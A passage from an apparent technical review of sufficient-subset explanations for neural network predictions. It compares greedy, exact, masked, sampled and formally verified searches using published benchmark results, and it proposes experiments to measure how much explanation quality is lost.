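| glass (9) | 7.82 | 7.68 | 2% | 0.15 s | 0.29 s |
| cleveland (13) | 9.23 | 8.92 | 3% | 0.34 s | 2.03 s |
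| breast-cancer (9) | 5.15 | 4.86 | 6% | 0.20 s | 0.41 s |
| cleve (13) | 8.62 | 7.89 | 9% | 0.32 s | 5.14 s |
| spect (22) | 7.31 | 6.44 | 14% | 0.07 s | 0.67 s |
| heart-statlog (13) | 8.13 | 7.09 | 15% | 0.15 s | 1.01 s |
| glass2 (9) | 5.20 | 4.51 | 15% | 0.15 s | 0.74 s |
| hepatitis (19) | 11.42 | 9.39 | 22% | 0.06 s | 2.89 s |
| voting (16) | 4.56 | 3.46 | 32% | 0.13 s | 0.25 s |

The surplus over the minimum was about two features for the hepatitis data and roughly one or less for the other datasets. Ignatiev and colleagues conclude that the advantage of minimum explanations is questionable, given how much longer they take to compute. That seems reasonable for these networks, although an extra feature matters more in the voting data, where three or four votes in Congress were usually enough to determine the predicted party.

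The averages may understate the problem for larger inputs. In seven of the nine datasets, at least one record needed all its features, and for such records every search gives the same result. The comparison also leaves out three datasets whose runs didn't finish, including the two with the most features. For networks that tell two handwritten digits apart, greedy deletion took an average of 53 seconds per image and kept 64% of the 784 pixels. The exact search found no minimum explanations within an hour.

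These searches handled single features from the start, so a coarse start didn't cause the surplus. Any loss from grouping would have to be measured against this baseline.

Finding a minimum explanation is easier for some kinds of network. In a neural additive model, each feature passes through its own small network, and the model adds up the results. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) compares minimal and minimum explanations for such models. Because the features don't interact, when there are two labels we can find a minimum explanation the same way as for a perceptron, and a coarse start is unnecessary.

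### What the remedies can repair

If a search divided the nine features into three groups of three at random, all three a's would end up in the same group only one time in 28. Repeating the search with several random groupings would therefore probably find {b1, c1}, but each grouping requires another full search. Regrouping helps less with images cut into rectangles. Moving the cuts can keep an object in one piece, but two distant details won't fit into the same small rectangle.

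After finding the first sufficient set, Wijayasingha masks its frames and searches the rest, repeating this until the remaining frames no longer keep the label. In the nine-feature example, this would find {b1, c1} after {a1, a2, a3}. One search through a 16-frame clip takes 135 model queries, so every further set adds substantially to the total. The method also misses smaller explanations that share a feature with one it has already found. It can also stop too early, because under masking the remaining frames may not keep the label together even when some of them would alone.

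When there are only a few groups, such as the sentences of a short text, an exact search over their combinations is often feasible. Watson and colleagues' LENS algorithm provides a template. It tests subsets from smallest to largest and skips any that contain a subset it has already accepted. Given exact values for how often each subset keeps the label, it finds all the minimal sufficient subsets, even if sufficiency isn't monotone. Applied to the three groups, it would return both A and the pair B and C, and refining both would lead to the smaller explanation.

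LENS can still miss the smallest explanation. Suppose the minimal explanations are {b1, b2, b3} and {b1, c1}, where the b features are in group B and c1 is in group C. Group B is sufficient alone, so LENS skips the combination of B and C, and refining B leaves {b1, b2, b3}. Removing those three features and searching again doesn't find {b1, c1} either, because it also contains b1.

Trying features in a different order takes little extra time. When Ignatiev and colleagues went through an image from the top left to the bottom right, the explanation consisted mostly of pixels near the bottom. They suggest removing pixels far from the centre first, or dark pixels before light ones, and show how this changes the explanations for two digits. But ranking groups by changing one at a time may not reveal the better choice when one explanation can replace another. In the nine-feature example, the label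 stays the same however A, B or C is changed on its own.

The fine-tuning step that Pevný and colleagues use starts by adding one feature. If the removals that follow only undo this addition, it tries adding two features, then three, up to five. Starting from {a1, a2, a3}, it has to add both b1 and c1 before it can drop all three original features. This works only if the search can add features from groups it has already dropped, which the level-by-level search doesn't allow.

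Fine-tuning is slow when there are many features to choose from. On small artificial records, it raised the average time of a flat search with gradient ranking from 0.01 to 0.43 seconds. With Banzhaf ranking and a level-by-level search, the time rose only from 0.05 to 0.07 seconds, because the search had fewer candidates at each level.

Once the coarse stage has reduced the input to a dozen features, an exact search over all 4,096 subsets becomes practical under masking. In the example with x1, x2 and x3, this search finds {x1}, which single deletions miss. If sufficiency is monotone, the exact search has to run before greedy deletion, because greedy deletion ends with a minimal explanation, which contains no smaller one. The exact search then finds the smallest explanation inside the kept groups, even if a poor deletion order would have missed it, but it can't recover b1 and c1 once the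 coarse stage has dropped B and C.

A lower bound on explanation size can show that further searching is pointless. In the nine-feature example, changing any one of the a's together with b1 or c1 can change the label, so an explanation must include at least one feature from each of these six pairs. The smallest set that does so is {b1, c1}, which means every explanation has at least two features. The three-feature result is therefore at most 1.5 times the minimum size, and {b1, c1} is provably the smallest explanation.

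Bassan and Katz note that larger sets of features that jointly change the label can improve the bound, but the number of queries rises steeply with the size of the sets. An image of 784 pixels has about 80 million triples of pixels.

If sufficiency is monotone, the most sensible approach is probably to test every combination of groups when there are few groups, refine the most promising combinations, and use a lower bound to decide whether to continue. With masking, a final exact search is worthwhile whenever the remaining set is small enough.

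### Comparing the measured gaps

The published figures use different yardsticks, so the table lists what each result was compared with.

| Search | Compared with | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Single fields, small networks (Ignatiev and colleagues) | true minimum | 1.02 to 1.32 times the size |
| Single pixels, digits (Bassan and Katz) | lower bound on the minimum | at most 1.61 times |
| Bundles without a second stage, digits (Bassan and Katz) | lower bound on the minimum | at most 5.13 times |
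| Flat search, JSON records (Pevný and colleagues) | planted pattern | 0.04 extra leaves |
| Level by level, JSON records (Pevný and colleagues) | planted pattern | 0.08 extra leaves |
| Linear bounds, digits (*FAME*) | a minimal explanation | 0.7 to 8.6 extra pixels |

The JSON results come closest to measuring the effect of a coarse start, because both searches ran on the same records with known answers. There, a coarse start seems to lose very little when one clear pattern decides the label. The bundle result looks much worse, but that search had no second stage. None of these experiments compares a complete two-stage search with the true minimum on a network trained on real data.

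### An experiment that would settle the size of the loss

Such a comparison is feasible on small inputs. For proved explanations, researchers could reuse the nine tabular datasets with known minimum sizes and run three searches on every record: an exact search, greedy deletion of single fields, and a two-stage greedy search that first drops groups of related fields. The two greedy searches should use the same ranking and a verifier that always reaches an answer. The difference in size between their explanations would measure the loss from the coarse start. The difference between single-field deletion and the exact search would measure how many extra fields greedy deletion keeps even without a coarse start.

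The two-stage search should also run with random groups of the same size to test whether concentrated evidence makes the difference. Adding the remedies one at a time would show which ones recover the missing explanations and how many extra queries each takes.

Video clips would suit the same test under masking. Wijayasingha calls exact minimality intractable, but TimeSformer, one of the models in that study, uses only eight frames per clip. Testing all 256 subsets of frames for each of a thousand clips would take 256,000 model queries. The coarse units could be pairs of neighbouring frames. The results would also show how often adding a frame makes a sufficient set insufficient.

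Tests on small inputs can't show how the loss from a coarse start grows with input size. For images, the experiment would have to rely on lower bounds on explanation size. These would need to be much tighter than the bounds for bundles, because otherwise a large gap between an explanation and its bound could mean either that the explanation is poor or that the bound is weak.

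## What tested and proved sufficiency each establish

Researchers also disagree about whether proving sufficiency is worth the extra computation. Masking tests one replacement for the dropped features and sampling tests many, but only a verifier covers every value in a range. Whether proof is worthwhile depends largely on how many explanations pass masking or sampling but fail verification.

### Two comparisons that seem to disagree

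Bassan and colleagues ran Anchors and SIS on 100 images per dataset and checked how many of the resulting subsets were sufficient under the ε rule.

| Method | Digits (MNIST) | Photographs (CIFAR-10) | Traffic signs (GTSRB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 25% | 3% | 17% |
| SIS | 22% | 0% | 6% |
| Verified search | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The verified search reaches 100% by design, because it drops a pixel only after proving that the explanation is still sufficient without it. The low rates for the other two methods are more informative, because most of their explanations failed even though the dropped pixels could change by only 1% of the brightness range (0.1% for photographs). If the comparison counted undecided checks as failures, the true rates would be higher. A search that uses the less demanding test isn't always faster. For digits, SIS took 323 seconds per image, while the verified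 search with abstraction took 122.

However, this comparison uses the verifiers' definition of sufficiency, which Anchors and SIS don't aim to meet. Anchors samples values for the dropped features and accepts a subset if the label usually stays the same. SIS replaces the dropped features with stand-in values and checks whether the score stays high enough.

Passing one of these tests doesn't imply passing another. Suppose a dropped pixel has a brightness of 0.80, ε is 0.01, and masking sets the pixel to 0. A proof under the ε rule covers every value from 0.79 to 0.81, while masking tests only 0. If the label changes only between 0.805 and 0.82, the explanation passes under masking and fails under the ε rule. If the label changes only below 0.5, it fails under masking and passes under the ε rule. A proof that lets the pixel take any value would cover both cases.

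Another experiment with Anchors and SIS gives a very different impression. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, tested explanations of handwritten digits in three ways. One test used an attack algorithm that shifts the dropped pixels by up to 0.12 in the directions that seem most likely to change the label. Another filled the dropped pixels with random values, and the third filled them with black. The table shows how many explanations kept the label in each test.

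| Method | Attack | Random values | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 97.5% | 91.1% | 16.1% |
| SIS | 98.1% | 90.7% | 46.1% |

The attack allowed changes 12 times as large as the proofs did, yet nearly all the explanations passed. One reason may be that this network had two hidden layers, while the one in the first comparison had seven. Another is that an attack can miss a counterexample. The share of explanations that survive an attack is therefore an upper limit on the share that are sufficient, and the share that a verifier can prove sufficient is a lower limit. Running both tests on the same network would show how far apart the two limits are.

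Filling the pixels with black was the simplest of the three tests and the hardest to pass. Blacking out a white stroke is a much larger change than shifting its brightness by 0.12. SIS passed only 46% of the time, probably because its search had used a different replacement value for the missing pixels.

### Objections to proof

A guarantee for every possible input also covers inputs that are very unlikely or impossible. Wang and colleagues object that absolute certainty often requires many features, which makes the explanation more complex. The ε rule excludes large changes but still covers strange combinations of small ones. For example, it might allow 400 pixels to change by 1% each in the directions that do the most harm. Camera noise would almost never produce that pattern, but an attacker could, so the extra coverage is more valuable when someone might be trying to fool the network.

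A proof also covers only changes up to ε, so a proof for 1% changes in brightness doesn't cover a shadow or a sticker on a traffic sign. Raising ε strengthens the guarantee but quickly makes the explanation larger. In the digit experiments by Bassan and colleagues, raising ε from 0.007 to 0.012 more than tripled the average explanation size.

A proved explanation can be very large. De Palma and colleagues explained the prediction of a network with about 230,000 ReLU nodes for one handwritten digit, letting each pixel outside the explanation change by up to a quarter of the brightness range. The explanation covered much of the image, and they call it "too large to be meaningful".

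To address this, De Palma and colleagues separately highlight the pixels for which the verifier found a counterexample, which they call a counterfactual. In the digit example, these pixels cover only a small part of the image and, they argue, point to an understandable change from one digit to another.

For example, on a network with nine input features trained on breast cancer data, the ordinary search keeps features 6, 7 and 9. It found a counterfactual only for feature 6 and ran out of time on the other two, so a reader can't tell whether they matter. The new search keeps one more feature, feature 8, but it finds counterfactuals for 6, 8 and 9 and leaves only feature 7 undecided.

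Unlike a sufficient subset, which shows what keeps the label, a counterfactual shows what would change it. Counterfactuals are easy to check, because running the network once on the altered input confirms the new label. But each one shows only one of possibly many ways to change the label. The digit is a single example, and only the researchers' own judgement supports the claim that the highlighted change is understandable.

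### Objections to masking

A masking test may rely entirely on one unnatural input, whereas a proof covers too many of them. Bassan, Eliav and Gur point out that combining real values with stand-ins can produce inputs unlike anything in the training data. The network's output on such an input may be weak evidence of how it handles real ones.

They add that searching for the smallest subset may make this worse, because more of the input is artificial as the subset shrinks. The search also tries many subsets and keeps those that leave the label unchanged, so it may select some where the network gives the right label by accident.

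Some stand-ins are less artificial than others. The language model BERT was trained on text containing a mask token, so replacing a word with this token produces input that at least resembles its training data. For video, Wijayasingha compared five ways to replace missing frames. The table shows how much each one changed the network's label probabilities, measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence (0 means no change) and multiplied by 10,000.

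| Stand-in | MC3-18 on UCF101 | V-JEPA 2 on Something-Something |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier frame | 3.6 | 107.6 |
| Later frame | 3.7 | 116.3 |
| Blend of neighbouring frames | 4.2 | 143.6 |
| Zeros | 10.6 | 189.7 |
| Average of the available frames | 10.9 | 187.4 |

Copying a nearby frame caused the least change in both cases, but its effect was much larger on Something-Something than on UCF101. This may be because many actions in Something-Something can be recognised only from the motion, while UCF101 contains actions, such as archery, that a single frame often reveals. However, the networks also differed.

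A stand-in isn't necessarily better because it changes the output only slightly. Neighbouring frames are often nearly identical, so a copy of one may still contain the information that was meant to be removed. Wijayasingha avoids AI-generated replacement frames for this reason, and the concern also applies, though less strongly, to copies.

### Sufficiency with high probability

Wang and colleagues take a middle course. They ask how likely the label is to stay the same when the dropped features take values typical of the data, which gives very unlikely inputs little weight.

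Their lower bound on this probability comes from the network's average output. Suppose the network answers "yes" when its output is at least T, and its output never exceeds U while S is fixed. Let p be the probability of a "yes" and E the average output. The "yes" cases contribute at most U each to the average and the others less than T, so

E ≤ pU + (1 − p)T, and therefore p ≥ (E − T)/(U − T)

If T is 0.5, U is 1 and the average output is 0.9, the label stays the same with a probability of at least 0.8.

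Wang and colleagues measured how much smaller explanations become when they don't have to guarantee the label. They used decision forests, not neural networks, on census records with 11 features. Guaranteeing the label took 39% of the features on average, while 18% were enough to keep it with an average probability of 0.95.

The probability depends on which values count as typical. On images of the digits 3 and 5, Wang and colleagues set Anchors to a target of 0.95, but its explanations kept the label with a probability of only about 0.66. Their own method reached 0.86 with the same number of pixels and 0.99 with ten. Anchors samples by altering the image, while this test drew values from a learned model of the data. The comparison favours their method because its search uses the same model. On the census records, which have far fewer features, Anchors reached 0.98.

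Sampling can rule out frequent failures but not rare ones. If the label stays the same in 3,000 independent samples, we can be 95% confident that it changes in fewer than one case in a thousand. This may be enough for sorting photographs, but not for a system that makes millions of safety decisions. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* gives an example of a missed failure in a network that adds up a separate contribution from each feature. Feature 2's contribution dips low enough to reverse a positive prediction, but the samples miss the dip. Only feature 1 contributes negatively in the samples, so fixing it at its actual value appears to guarantee a positive prediction when it does not.

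### Realistic inputs and stability

Another option is to keep the "for all" but apply it only to realistic inputs. If R is the set of these inputs, the condition becomes

∀ z ∈ R: (zᵢ = xᵢ for every i ∈ S) ⇒ c(z) = c(x)

Amir, Bassan and Katz study the computational difficulty of explanations restricted to realistic inputs in *Hard to Explain* (2024). The restriction can make explanations smaller. For example, if a record contains both a date of birth and an age, fixing the date of birth rules out most ages.

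Sufficiency also remains monotone, for the same reason as under the other "for all" rules, so searches that rely on it being monotone would still work.

The difficulty is defining R. For photographs, the definition would probably have to be another network that detects unfamiliar inputs, and the verifier would have to analyse both networks together. If the second network wrongly rejects a realistic input, the proof doesn't cover that input.

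A subset that is sufficient under masking can also stop being sufficient when more of the original input is restored. Stability guarantees address this weakness. A subset is stable if restoring any of the dropped features leaves the label unchanged. A weaker version limits how many features can be restored. Xue, Alur and Wong (2023) obtain such guarantees by smoothing the network, or averaging its outputs over many randomly masked copies of the input. Jin and colleagues (2025) require only that the label stay the same with high probability.

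Stability would rule out the earlier example in which {x1} and {x1, x2, x3} are sufficient but {x1, x2} is not. But it covers only inputs where each feature has either its actual value or its stand-in, so a feature could still change the label by taking another value.

### Networks that output their own explanation

Bassan, Eliav and Gur avoid the search by training a network to produce a sufficient subset along with its prediction. Their method, sufficient subset training, adds a second output that gives each feature a number between 0 and 1. Features with a value of at least 0.5 form the subset.

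During training, each input passes through the network twice. The first pass produces the label and the subset. The second keeps the features in the subset and replaces the rest. Training then minimises

L = L_pred + λL_faith + ξL_card

The first term penalises wrong labels, the second penalises a different label on the second pass, and the third penalises large subsets. The weights λ and ξ balance the three terms. The replacement values can come from a fixed stand-in, random sampling or an attack, depending on which kind of sufficiency the network should learn.

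The network is trained on partly replaced inputs throughout, so they are no longer out of distribution. The table shows the image results for training with attacks of ε = 0.12.

| Images | Share of pixels in the subset | Label survived the attack | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.4% | 99.3% | +0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | 13.0% | 90.4% | −1.96% |
| ImageNet | 0.5% | 80.9% | −4.7% |

An ImageNet explanation took about a ten-thousandth of a second, compared with more than four minutes for SIS. For film reviews, the subsets contained 29% of the tokens when training used the mask token, and 98% of these subsets kept the label. When training used random replacement tokens, the subsets contained 50% of the tokens. Accuracy fell by less than 1% in both cases.

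These subsets have not been proved sufficient, and about one in five ImageNet explanations failed under attack. Their small size is also partly misleading, because training against attacks tends to make a network more resistant to small changes, and if no permitted change can alter the label, even an empty subset is sufficient. A subset of 11 pixels, the average for MNIST, may therefore reflect the network's robustness more than what it recognises in the digit.

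The method also can't explain a network that is already in use, because it produces a new network that may rely on different features. For a developer who hasn't trained the network yet, this limitation matters less than the additional training, which takes at least twice as much computation.

### One explanation among many

Even a proved minimal explanation identifies only one sufficient set of features. Suppose a lender's network rejects an application, and the applicant's income and postcode are each sufficient on their own for the rejection. An explanation that contains only the income is correct, but it could mislead a reader into thinking the postcode played no part. To rule out a role for a feature, an auditor would have to show that no minimal explanation contains it.

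Wijayasingha's October 2026 preprint looks for several explanations of the same video. It adapts SIS to frames and counts a set of frames as sufficient if the predicted label's probability falls by no more than 10% relative to the full clip. It replaces each missing frame with a copy of the closest earlier frame that remains, or of the closest later one if no earlier frame remains.

To test the ranking behind the search, Wijayasingha added frames from the highest-ranked down and tracked the label's probability. The insertion score is the area under the resulting probability curve, so it is higher when the most useful frames come first.

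| Network | Wijayasingha's ranking | Best other method | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| MC3-18 | 0.764 | 0.737 | 0.657 |
| R3D-18 | 0.699 | 0.597 | 0.556 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 0.783 | 0.605 | 0.572 |
| TimeSformer | 0.657 | 0.498 | 0.460 |

The method's ranking was the best for all four networks, though only narrowly for MC3-18. As with ReX, the measure favours the method, because the method builds its ranking from the network's confidence on similarly masked clips.

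V-JEPA 2 had 3.6 sufficient sets per clip, compared with 1.9 for TimeSformer, and was also more accurate (67% compared with 48%). Wijayasingha suggests that networks with several independent sources of evidence may be more robust. This fits earlier work on images, but a comparison of two networks that differ in many other ways is weak evidence for it.

The errors are more revealing. In one clip, a person pretends to put an object into a backpack and then takes it out again. V-JEPA 2 mislabelled this as "stuffing something into something". The sufficient sets for that label came mainly from the early part of the clip. Another set included the frame in which the person takes the object back. When only this set was visible, the probability of the correct label rose from 9% to 91%.

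The same clip therefore contains enough frames for either label, depending on which ones the search masks. This can't happen under either "for all" rule. If a set of features guaranteed the correct label for every permitted value of the rest, the full clip would also receive that label, because it is one of the permitted inputs. A masking test doesn't guarantee that the original input receives the same label. It shows how the network responds to part of the evidence, which helps explain why it made a mistake but doesn't establish what would happen if the hidden frames were different.

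### What would decide between them

For a safety-critical system, the choice between testing and proof depends on how the input can vary in practice. If engineers have measured the sensor noise and it stays within ε, a proof covers the changes they expect. If the main danger is fog or a damaged sign, a proof about small brightness changes covers the wrong inputs, and tests on realistic images would be more useful. If an attacker could choose the changes, testing random samples would not be enough.

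For debugging, a masking explanation is useful if it leads to a correction that works. Pevný and colleagues' malware explanations met this standard. They showed that the network relied on dates, and the explanations made sense after the researchers removed that clue. Developers could compare methods by planting such faults in a network and counting how many each method reveals in a given time. A proof of sufficiency would add little, since retraining the network is a more direct check.

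It would also help to run all the methods on the same network and images, and to test every explanation by masking with several replacement values, sampling realistic values, running adversarial attacks and attempting a proof. This would show whether the large gap between the two comparisons of Anchors and SIS comes from the networks or from the tests. The results should list undecided proof attempts separately.

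When an explanation is for a person, what matters most is whether it helps them understand the prediction. Bassan and colleagues call it a common assumption that smaller explanations are better, and their experiments measure size and time rather than understanding. In the user study in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, participants had no clear preference between the two formats, and a preference wouldn't show understanding.

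A better study would show people an input, its label and an explanation, then ask them to predict the label after specific changes to the input. Some participants would see a small tested subset, others a larger proved one, and others the proved subset with a counterfactual. Some of the changes should be to the dropped features, because a small explanation could make people too confident that those features don't matter. If people predict the label better with ten tested pixels than with 150 proved ones, the tested explanation is the better choice for them, even though its guarantee is weaker.
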